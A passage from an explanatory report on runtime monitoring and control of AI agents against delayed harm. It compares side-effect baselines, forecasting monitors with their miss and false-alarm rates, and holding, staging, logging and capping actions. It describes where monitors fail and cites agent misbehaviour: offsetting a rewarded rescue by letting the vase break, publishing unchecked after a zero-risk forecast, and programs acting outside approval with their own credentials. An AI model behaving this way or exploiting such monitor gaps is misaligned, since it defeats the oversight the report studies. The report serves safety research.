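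A loss that arrives after *k* steps is multiplied by γ<sup>*k*</sup>, where γ is the discount factor. If a step is a day and γ is 0.9, harm on day 60 counts for 0.2% of what the same harm would count for today. If γ is 0.99, it counts for 55%. A designer who worries about late effects therefore needs a discount factor very close to 1 and a model that is still accurate that far ahead.

### The door and the vase

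Two years later, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) showed that using the rollout can penalize an agent for a delayed effect without giving it a reason to prevent that effect. In the paper's example, an agent opens the door of a house to leave for a store. The wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

With a stepwise baseline, the penalties come out as follows:

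1. The agent opens the door. If it then does nothing, the vase breaks. If it had not opened the door, the vase would have survived. The agent pays for the vase.
2. The agent walks away and leaves the door open. The vase breaks, but it would also have broken if the agent had done nothing at this point. The agent pays nothing more.
3. If the agent closes the door instead, the vase survives, but the agent gets no refund.

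Suppose a broken vase costs 10 points and closing the door costs 1 point of time.

| | Total cost with stepwise baseline | Total cost with initial baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 10 | 10 |
| Close the door | 11 | 1 |

The agent leaves the door open under the stepwise baseline and closes it under the initial baseline. A related measure, attainable utility, makes the stepwise result worse because it penalizes gains as well as losses. The agent would therefore incur a second penalty for saving a vase that was about to break.

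A similar problem arises when an office agent suspends nightly backups before moving a database. The agent receives a penalty for the suspension, because the rollout shows backups staying off if it does nothing more. After that, a stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to turn them back on.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended the initial baseline in 2020, although their 2018 paper had already described its drawback, which they call *offsetting*. For example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken. If the penalty treats the rescued vase as a deviation from this baseline, the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt so that it breaks after all.

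Closing the door and putting the vase back both bring the world closer to what it would have been without the agent, so the initial baseline rewards both actions. The stepwise baseline rewards neither. To tell them apart, the designer has to specify which changes the user wanted. The initial baseline also becomes harder to simulate the longer the agent works, because the model has to reconstruct months in which other people would have acted differently without the agent.

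### When later steps make earlier ones safe

An inaction rollout also assumes that the agent does nothing after the action, so it predicts a broken vase when the door opens, even for an agent that always closes doors. Many sensible plans look dangerous if they stop halfway, such as taking a website offline to update it. A monitor that refused every action with a harmful inaction rollout would block these plans at the first step, and the agent could not even open the door to leave the house.

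This pessimism is partly justified for runtime assurance. If the fallback is to halt the agent, the agent does nothing after the monitor switches to it, as in the inaction rollout. The rollout then tests whether the state after the action is still recoverable by halting, and it isn't when the door is open.

A designer can avoid many of these refusals by giving the monitor a better fallback to simulate. If a trusted routine can close the door within a minute and the wind needs five, the monitor can let the agent open it. In the black-box Simplex design, the agent would instead submit the opening and closing as one sequence, which the monitor could finish by itself. Simulating the agent's stated plan would be less safe, because the agent might not follow it.

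### Language models as forecasters

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in small grid worlds, where a program can calculate every outcome. Nobody has a simulator that can do this for a company's customers, suppliers and software. The 2026 systems instead use a language model to predict consequences from general knowledge. Researchers call a model used this way a *world model*.

In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each action, a language model receives the task, the current screen, the last few steps, the agent's plan and a set of safety rules. It predicts how the screen will change and, in a sentence or two, how the action will affect the rest of the task, for example by creating an irreversible obstacle. It then lists any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high,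 the agent has to propose a different action and revise its plan.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, an agent changes the computer's own version of the Python programming language to get a project running. The project works, but other programs that need the old version break later. Chen and colleagues do not simulate the steps in between because they consider long chains of predictions unreliable.

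*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically to forecast. Given the first part of a run, the model writes a summary of what will happen next and uses it to judge whether the run is safe. Half of the training reward depends on how well the summary matches what actually followed, and half on whether it leads to a correct judgement. The 75,180 training examples came from simulated runs in which one language model played the agent and another made up the results of its tool calls.

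*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on when a monitor should intervene. It marks three steps in each unsafe run: the first sign of risk, the action that breaks a rule, and the last step at which intervening can still prevent the harm. The monitor can let an action pass, ask for clarification or stop it. Its training reward is highest for letting actions pass before the first sign of risk, asking for clarification between that sign and the violation, and stopping actions from the violation until the last step at which the harm is preventable.

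*DreamGuard* (2026) compresses the agent's run into a set of numbers and predicts how they will change after the proposed action, without putting the forecast into words. It scores both the immediate danger and the risk built up so far.

### How early they warn, and how often wrongly

Xiong and colleagues tested how much of a run their monitor needs by showing it only the first part. The table gives the share of test cases that still ended unsafely. AgentDojo and AgentLAB test attacks on agents, and LPS-Bench tests whether agents recognise risks when planning long tasks.

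| Part of the run visible | AgentDojo | AgentLAB | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 16.6% | 28.8% | 84.2% |
| First quarter | 14.1% | 20.0% | 49.8% |
| First half | 7.2% | 17.3% | 27.9% |
| All | 5.4% | 8.8% | 7.5% |

On LPS-Bench, the monitor prevented about two-fifths of the unsafe outcomes using only the first quarter of the run. The prefix monitor did worse on coding agents, with a median lead time of zero, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. It is harder to tell how many harmless actions the monitor blocked. Agents completed 68% of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks both with and without it, but the main results for the other benchmarks cover only unsafe outcomes.

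Gu and colleagues directly measured how early monitors intervene. The smaller of their two monitors first intervened at the last step where harm could still be prevented in 29.7% of unsafe runs, one action before that in 29.4%, and earlier still in 19.5%. In the other 21.3%, it intervened too late or not at all. Most of its timely warnings therefore came with at most one action to spare. That is enough time to refuse the action, but not to run a fallback that needs two days to restore a database.

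They also tested other monitors on the same five benchmarks, which contain 4,033 runs. The last two rows show general-purpose models that were given a prompt but no special training.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| SafePred, 8 billion parameters | 36.1% | 34.8% |
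| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |

Chen and colleagues had reported a much lower false-alarm rate for SafePred, 4.5%, but they used a larger model and a different test, and they counted false alarms per action rather than per run. If errors are independent, a rate of 4.5% per action gives a 34% chance of at least one false alarm in a run of nine actions.

Interrupting a fifth of safe runs would be a serious problem where harm is rare. If one run in 200 is harmful, the smaller StepSafe monitor would interrupt about 40 safe runs in every 200 and have a 72% chance of stopping the harmful one in time. Gu and colleagues showed, however, that the monitor detects more than risky topics. When they paired safe and unsafe runs of the same task, it classified both runs correctly in 75.5% of the 327 pairs.

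### Delayed harm in the tests

Few of these results concern harm that occurs after the agent has finished. Chen and colleagues put 44 of the 100 tasks in OS-Harm, one of their two benchmarks, in a long-term group. These include tasks in which an agent might write insecure code or change file permissions. A language model judged whether the agent had followed the safety rules, so the judgment did not depend on whether a break-in later occurred.

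The agent followed the rules in 41 of the 44 tasks without a monitor and in all 44 with SafePred. With a general safety prompt, it also followed them in all 44 but completed only one task. The paper reports a 35% completion rate for SafePred on these tasks, but that is the figure for all 100 tasks. Its other counts imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a monitor. Chen and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks hardly represent delayed or cumulative harm.

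The labelling instructions in *StepSafe* define the harm step as one of the agent's own actions, the first that irreversibly changes something outside the agent, leaks information or otherwise does damage. A labeller who saw only the record of the price clean-up would probably call that run safe.

### Whether the forecasts do the work

A monitor that forecasts may perform well for reasons unrelated to its forecasts. Xiong and colleagues tested this by removing the forecasts. Averaged over the three benchmarks, unsafe outcomes rose from 7.2% to 12.3% when the monitor had to judge without first summarizing what it expected to happen, and to 14.9% when they also left forecasting out of its training. When they gave the monitor a summary of what actually happened in the rest of the simulated run, the rate was 5.2%. Forecasting therefore helped, and perfect forecasts would have helped only a little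 more, but the test did not cover the weeks after the run.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent benefit. They tested four models as agents, and each model also served as its own forecaster. When forecasts could block actions in office tasks, all four agents scored higher on keeping to their permissions, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. However, two of them completed noticeably less work, and the agents processed about six times as much text. In household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one model and fell for three.

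When the agents could choose whether to consult the forecaster, they did so in a quarter to a half of the office runs, and safety did not consistently improve. Sometimes a forecast made an agent less careful. In one run, the agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and published its work without checking further.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the forecast's explanation with irrelevant text, and one agent's safety score rose by 3.5 points. They interpret this as a sign that agents do not use the content of forecasts. But they left the veto in place, so the result shows only that the explanation was not what made the agent safer. When they also reversed the veto, the safety score reached 90, but task completion fell from 82 to 14, and an agent that gets so little done has few chances to break a rule.

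In another experiment, each action was tried in an isolated copy of the environment before it was allowed, so its immediate result was observed instead of forecast. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary forecasts. The agent still broke rules later in the run, because testing one action does not cover the actions that follow.

### What a learned forecast can establish

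A forecast can include a delayed effect only if the model behind it contains the mechanism that causes the effect. Xiong and colleagues describe an agent that has set up a graphics program on a shared computer and later plans to update a driver to train a model. The update would remove a component that the graphics program needs. A forecaster can predict this if it has information about the earlier setup and about which driver versions support the component, but the update looks routine if either piece of information is missing.

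Predictions also get worse when models have to look further ahead. Zhao and colleagues asked models to predict whether the current action, or a specific action up to five steps later, would be risky. Several models found far fewer of the risky actions when predicting beyond the current one. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because most actions are harmless. For example, if 5% of actions are risky, a model that never predicts risk is right 95% of the time.

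A forecast that depends on a chain of predictions becomes less reliable with each prediction added. If each is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of 20 will be entirely right only 36% of the time. The number of predictions matters more than the number of days the forecast covers. Forecasting how a customer will respond to a letter takes several predictions, even if she responds within an hour of reading it, while forecasting that the letter will arrive on Thursday takes only one.

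Training examples are scarcest for the harms that take longest to appear. Language models produced the safety labels used to train both *JANUS* and *StepSafe* by reading records of runs. To label a real clean-up job, somebody would have to wait 60 days for the invoices and trace any mistakes back to it. Xiong and colleagues used 18,665 unsafe examples. If one job in 200 is harmful, collecting that many would take about 3.7 million real jobs. Simulated runs are quicker, but they contain only the delayed harms that the simulating model can already generate.

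Learned forecasts therefore do not support the kind of guarantee that predictor feedback gives for a tank or a car, where the designer has a model and a limit on its error. They can still prevent much harm, because many delayed harms come from common mistakes. A competent system administrator would expect trouble from a changed Python version, a password stored in plain text or a deleted log. People have written a lot about such mistakes, and language models have been trained on much of it. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, two general-purpose models given only a prompt balanced missed harm and false alarms better than either version of StepSafe. This suggests that forecasts will improve as general models do, at least for harms that people have written about.

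The overwritten prices are a fair test of this optimism. On day 0, a knowledgeable reader of the agent's plan could object that a rare price code may not be a typo, and could look up when the invoices go out and when the storage system deletes old backups. A good forecaster could do the same and give a warning before the loss point. But it would give the same warning about a harmless job that replaced rare codes, because only the contracts show which codes are valid. The company would still have to check the contracts, but it would know on day 0 that it had 28 days to do so.

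## Holding, limiting or forbidding actions

Even with 28 days' warning, the company would depend on somebody comparing the prices with the contracts in time. It could rely less on a timely response by holding the agent's changes before they take effect, limiting their number, or forbidding them.

### A risk that the monitor cannot reduce

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve, make the most sweeping case for this approach in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They study AI agents that trade, move money and change software.

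In their model, an agent can do damage in two ways. It can drift out of its permitted limits, for example by slowly building up too large a trading position. A monitor can prevent this if it detects the drift and reacts before the agent reaches the limit. The agent can also make an irreversible commit, such as sending a wire transfer or deleting a live database. Nagaraj and Lee assume that such a commit takes no time, and that its average rate depends only on which actions are available to the agent, not on anything the monitor does. If the rate is constant, then:

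*chance of at least one irreversible commit = 1 − e^(−rate × time)*

This follows from dividing the period into *n* short intervals. The chance of a commit in each interval is about rate × time / *n*, so the chance of no commit in any of them is about (1 − rate × time / *n*)^*n*. As *n* grows, this approaches e^(−rate × time).

One of their examples is a coding agent that makes one irreversible commit a day on average. Its monitor detects a drift in about 46 seconds, and the drift takes 100 seconds to reach the limit, so the monitor can stop it in time. But the chance of at least one irreversible commit is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, over a day and 99.9% over a week. More monitors, faster checks or greater powers to intervene would not change either figure. The chance would fall only if the agent made irreversible commits less often, which in this model requires taking actions away from it.

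The numbers are illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee also ran a simulation in which the chance of catastrophe stayed the same under every monitoring policy, but they generated the commit times independently of the monitor, so no other result was possible.

### When the assumption fails

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that the monitor cannot affect the rate of harmful commits, but that assumption is often false for a filter on an agent's tool calls. The model includes monitors that read an action before a gate allows or blocks it, and it includes human approval as a runtime control. If a filter refuses nine out of ten harmful commits, the rate falls from one a day to one every ten days, and the chance of at least one in a day falls from 63% to 9.5%. Even a monitor that can't recognise a harmful commit reduces the risk if it halts the agent for another reason. Halting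 the agent at noon leaves it only half a day to do damage, which lowers the chance to 39%.

Nagaraj and Lee reply that a halt helps only if it comes before the commit, and that the controller detects the commit only when it happens. This is true of a monitor that checks results at intervals, and of a filter when harmful and harmless actions look the same beforehand, as they did with the price clean-up. In those cases the formula shows how quickly a small risk per action adds up, but it does not show that runtime controls are ineffective against irreversible actions in general.

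Nagaraj and Lee also consider a commit that takes some time between its start and the point of no return. The monitor can then prevent some commits, and if the interval is longer than the time needed to detect and react, the commit is no harder to stop than a slow drift. A designer can create such an interval with a settlement delay, for example by making a payment final only after a day. Even a single monitor then has a day to act, which adding more monitors to an instant transfer could not achieve. Nagaraj and Lee count the delay as prevention rather than monitoring, because the designer restricts the agent's actions before it starts work.

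The distinction between prevention and monitoring is less sharp in practice. Delaying a payment prevents harm only if somebody uses the time to find the problem and cancel the payment. Their main example of prevention, a limit on order size at the gateway to an exchange, requires checking every order while the agent is running. The limit differs from their monitors mainly in that it applies a fixed rule without waiting for signs of trouble.

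### Staging, compensating and logging

A *staged commit* holds an action's outward effect in a buffer before releasing it. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that does this for a whole task:

1. The agent changes files in a separate copy, which it can read as if the changes were real.
2. Messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox.
3. The system records which results the agent used to produce each later file or message.
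4. At the end, it checks everything together, then either releases it or discards it.

Checking the whole task can expose harmful combinations of steps that each look harmless. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log, and post the summary to colleagues. In 45 test workflows with such risks, Cordon stopped every violation before release, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around five types of risk, so the result is little evidence of how Cordon would handle other types.

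One of the workflows ran a clean-up command that would have deleted many files in a folder where the agent was allowed to work. Cordon counted the staged deletions and discarded them because they exceeded its limit. A similar limit would have flagged the 2,000 price changes as a large job, but would not have detected that they were wrong. Tasks finished about a quarter faster with Cordon than without it, but this excludes the time spent waiting for approval, which may be the main drawback of holding actions.

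Some actions can't be delayed because the agent needs their results to continue. When booking a trip, for example, it has to reserve a flight before it can choose a matching hotel. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets reservations go through immediately and cancels them if the task fails. Such a cancellation is called a *compensating action*. Atomix holds the confirmation email until the whole booking is ready, and until then tells the agent only that the email is queued. The researchers tested 500 bookings that failed or became invalid before the email should have been sent.

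| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation only | 400 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email wrongly classed | 300 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid bookings. But every reason for cancelling, such as a failed tool or a timeout, was known before the email was sent. Mohammadi and colleagues leave it to other software to check an email's content, so without such a check, Atomix would send an email that quoted the wrong price for a successful booking. They also point out that no system of this kind can release two irreversible actions as a single unit, because the second may fail after the first has been released.

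Even when compensation works, it also has a cost, such as a cancellation fee. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes compensation as weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions.

Restoring the agent to an earlier state can add to the harm. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends Bob 500 dollars and then crashes. The software restores the agent to a point before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and sends it again. The bank would normally reject a duplicate, but the agent generates a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new payment. In the paper's experiment, all ten restores led to a duplicate, compared with none in ten runs without a restore.

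Zheng and colleagues propose an *effect log*, a record of irreversible actions that survives the restore. If the restored agent repeats an action, the system returns the recorded reply without carrying out the action again. This prevents a second payment but does not recover the first. If the new request differs in substance, such as in its recipient, the system blocks it until someone explicitly approves a new course of action. Zheng and colleagues had not yet built this system, but *Resume Means Resume* (2026) provides a similar fix and tests five agent frameworks for the problem.

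Another problem with holding an action is that the facts behind it can change while it waits. For example, a customer may cancel an order before the payment for it goes out. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) proposes comparing the facts the agent relied on with the current ones just before release. If a relevant fact has changed, the system rejects the action and the agent has to redo the work. Every action also has to wait when the approving service is down.

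These systems protect only against actions that pass through them. In a local test, Salas gave some programs their own credentials, and the programs used them to produce eight effects outside the approval process. A later comparison of records detected all eight but could not prevent or reverse them.

### Classing actions by how they can be undone

To decide which actions to hold, a designer has to know which ones can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes and give draft labels to 536 tools that agents can use.

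| Class | What it covers | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Reading without changing anything | 333 |
| R1 | Changes that can be restored exactly | 31 |
| R2 | Changes that leave a limited, acceptable difference | 18 |
| R3 | By default, destructive changes within a closed system | 39 |
| R4 | Delivery of content to outsiders, and any unrecognised action | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that do more than read are in R4. A public message stays in R4 even if the agent can delete it, because people may already have read it.

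The labels are hard to get right. When one author reviewed 148 tools with the help of an AI system, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. Some differences came from assumptions about who might see a change or who could carry out the recovery. Saving a version in Git, a program that tracks changes to files, was labeled exactly reversible, but experiments showed that the documented undo command did not restore everything if a merge was in progress.

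An action's class can also change with time, even if the action and the tool stay the same. Overwriting a price stops being exactly reversible when the last clean backup expires, if not sooner. Under the scheme, a designer can count an action as R1 because of a saved copy, but must state how long the copy will last.

### When waiting reveals anything

Holding an action extends the deadline for a warning until its release. The hold prevents harm only if evidence appears early enough for someone to cancel the action before then.

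Evidence may appear by itself or only if somebody looks for it. If it comes only from people's reactions after release, holding the action just postpones the harm. Three invented cases show how much the usefulness of a hold depends on the action.

| Action on hold | What waiting may show | What a check may show | What appears only after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment, for two days | The agent submits the same invoice twice | The supplier says the bank details are false | The goods are faulty |
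| A deletion, with the files inaccessible for 30 days | A program that needs the files fails | A contract requires the company to keep them | Little, unless someone needs them later |
| A software package, for one day | Little, because nobody is using it | A test fails | It crashes on a customer's unusual computer |

Waiting helps most with the deletion, because people notice that files are missing while the company can still restore them. This works only if the files are inaccessible during the hold, since nobody misses files they can still read. A thirty-day hold is also too short for records that an auditor requests once a year.

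A payment hold helps against false bank details if somebody calls the supplier during the hold, but not against faulty goods that arrive a month later. The company could instead hold the payment until it has inspected the goods. For the software package, nearly all the benefit of a hold comes from testing during it, so an extra day without tests adds almost nothing.

The price clean-up is similar to the package. If the company held the changes for a month, customers would still see the old, correct prices, so no complaints would reveal the fault. But the hold would let the company check the list of 2,000 proposed changes against the signed contracts. Checking 20 of them would take five hours, at 15 minutes each, and would expose the fault because all 2,000 are wrong. A sample that small would usually miss a fault that affected only a few of the changes.

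Evidence also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. A language model made these judgements, so the percentages are uncertain, but they suggest that when an action is held for longer, somebody needs to be responsible for reading the evidence that arrives.

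Holding an action can itself cause harm. A supplier may need the money, a deletion may be meant to protect people's privacy, and a software package may fix a security flaw that attackers are already using. A designer therefore has to compare the harm of waiting with the harm the hold might prevent.

### Keeping backups longer

When a change can't be delayed, the company can instead keep the means of reversing it. If it keeps backups for 60 days rather than 30, the last clean copy of the prices survives until day 60. A restore takes two days, so it can start as late as day 58, which is 17 days after the complaint on day 41.

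How much this helps in general depends on how long faults stay hidden. Suppose the chance of a first complaint is the same each day until one arrives, and the first complaint takes 41 days on average. The chance that nobody has complained by day 28 is then e^(−28/41), or 51%. By day 58 it is 24%. Doubling the retention period therefore roughly halves the failures.

Keeping backups beyond 60 days would not prevent any more wrong invoices in this example, because the restore has to finish before the invoices go out. The company still needs a scheduled comparison with the contracts for the remaining 24% of cases.

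Sixty nightly backups take up twice as much storage as thirty if each is a full copy. Keeping only one copy a week after the first month would add four or five copies instead of thirty, but the newest clean copy might then be almost a week older than the fault and lack legitimate changes from that week. With longer retention, deleted personal data also stays in the backups longer. Keeping backups longer slows the agent less than any other measure here, but backups can reverse only changes to the company's own data.

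### Releasing to a few people first

Some effects appear only after release, so a designer may have to let a small part of the harm happen to prevent the rest. Suppose an agent writes a software update for 100,000 users, and the update destroys the data of one user in 1,000. Releasing it to everyone would harm about 100 people. A first release to 1,000 users would harm one person on average and have a 63% chance of revealing the fault. A first release to 3,000 users would raise that chance to 95% but harm three people on average.

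These figures hold only if the fault shows up during the trial and affected users report it. If the damage takes 60 days to appear, the trial has to last at least 60 days, while 97,000 people wait for an update that may well be harmless.

A small release also produces less evidence. If the company applied the price clean-up to 1% of its customers, about 20 of them would get wrong prices instead of 2,000. If each affected customer is equally likely to complain, the first complaint would take 100 times as long to arrive, on average. The company would avoid most of the harm at first, but after a month without complaints it might conclude that the change was safe and apply it to everyone. Gradual release therefore works best when the company measures the results itself instead of waiting for complaints.

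### Capping the scale

The company can also limit how much a fault could cost if it isn't found in time. As with an exposure budget, the longer a fault can stay hidden, the less the agent may do each day. Suppose correcting a wrong price costs at most 50 euros, the company can bear a loss of 10,000 euros, and a fault may stay hidden for 60 days. The agent may then change only three prices a day, so a clean-up of 2,000 records would take almost two years. Checking each day's changes by the next day would shorten the clean-up to ten days.

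The cap can be simpler than an exposure budget because the company needs only one upper bound on the loss, rather than a separate charge for each type of action. But a cap of three emails a day would not protect the company if one email with the whole customer database attached could ruin it. The company would have to limit what the agent can read or attach, or stop it from sending email.

### Whether open-ended work is still possible

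Removing an ability is the surest of these measures. Nagaraj and Lee's examples include revoking a coding agent's access to live systems and removing a customer-service agent's ability to make payments. If the agent has no other route to the same effect, the rate of such commits drops to zero, including useful ones.

Critics can object that these measures solve the problem by giving up on open-ended agents, the kind that caused it. An agent that works in an isolated copy, changes no more than three prices a day and never writes to a customer may be safe, but it no longer does open-ended work.

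The objection is weaker than it seems, because an agent's outside effects can be limited without limiting its thinking. It can search, compare and write programs freely in an isolated copy, then submit the result for checking. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs with a gate that required approval for any action in classes R2 to R4, and for sending data to unapproved destinations after the agent had read any data. The gate would have required approval for 1,904 of 8,761 calls, leaving almost four-fifths uninterrupted.

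However, only 119 of those runs succeeded without needing any approval. Most of the steps were harmless, but a typical task included at least one that wasn't. At a minute per request, the approvals would take a person about 32 hours. The classes did not reduce this burden, since a rule that distinguished only reading from writing would have produced 1,895 requests. These runs come from benchmarks and a single older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the proportions may differ for other work.

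The objection is strongest when each step depends on someone else's response to the previous one. An agent negotiating with a supplier needs a reply to one email before it can write the next. With a one-day hold on every message, an exchange that needs ten emails from the agent would take at least ten days, and the hold would still not show how the supplier will react to any of them.
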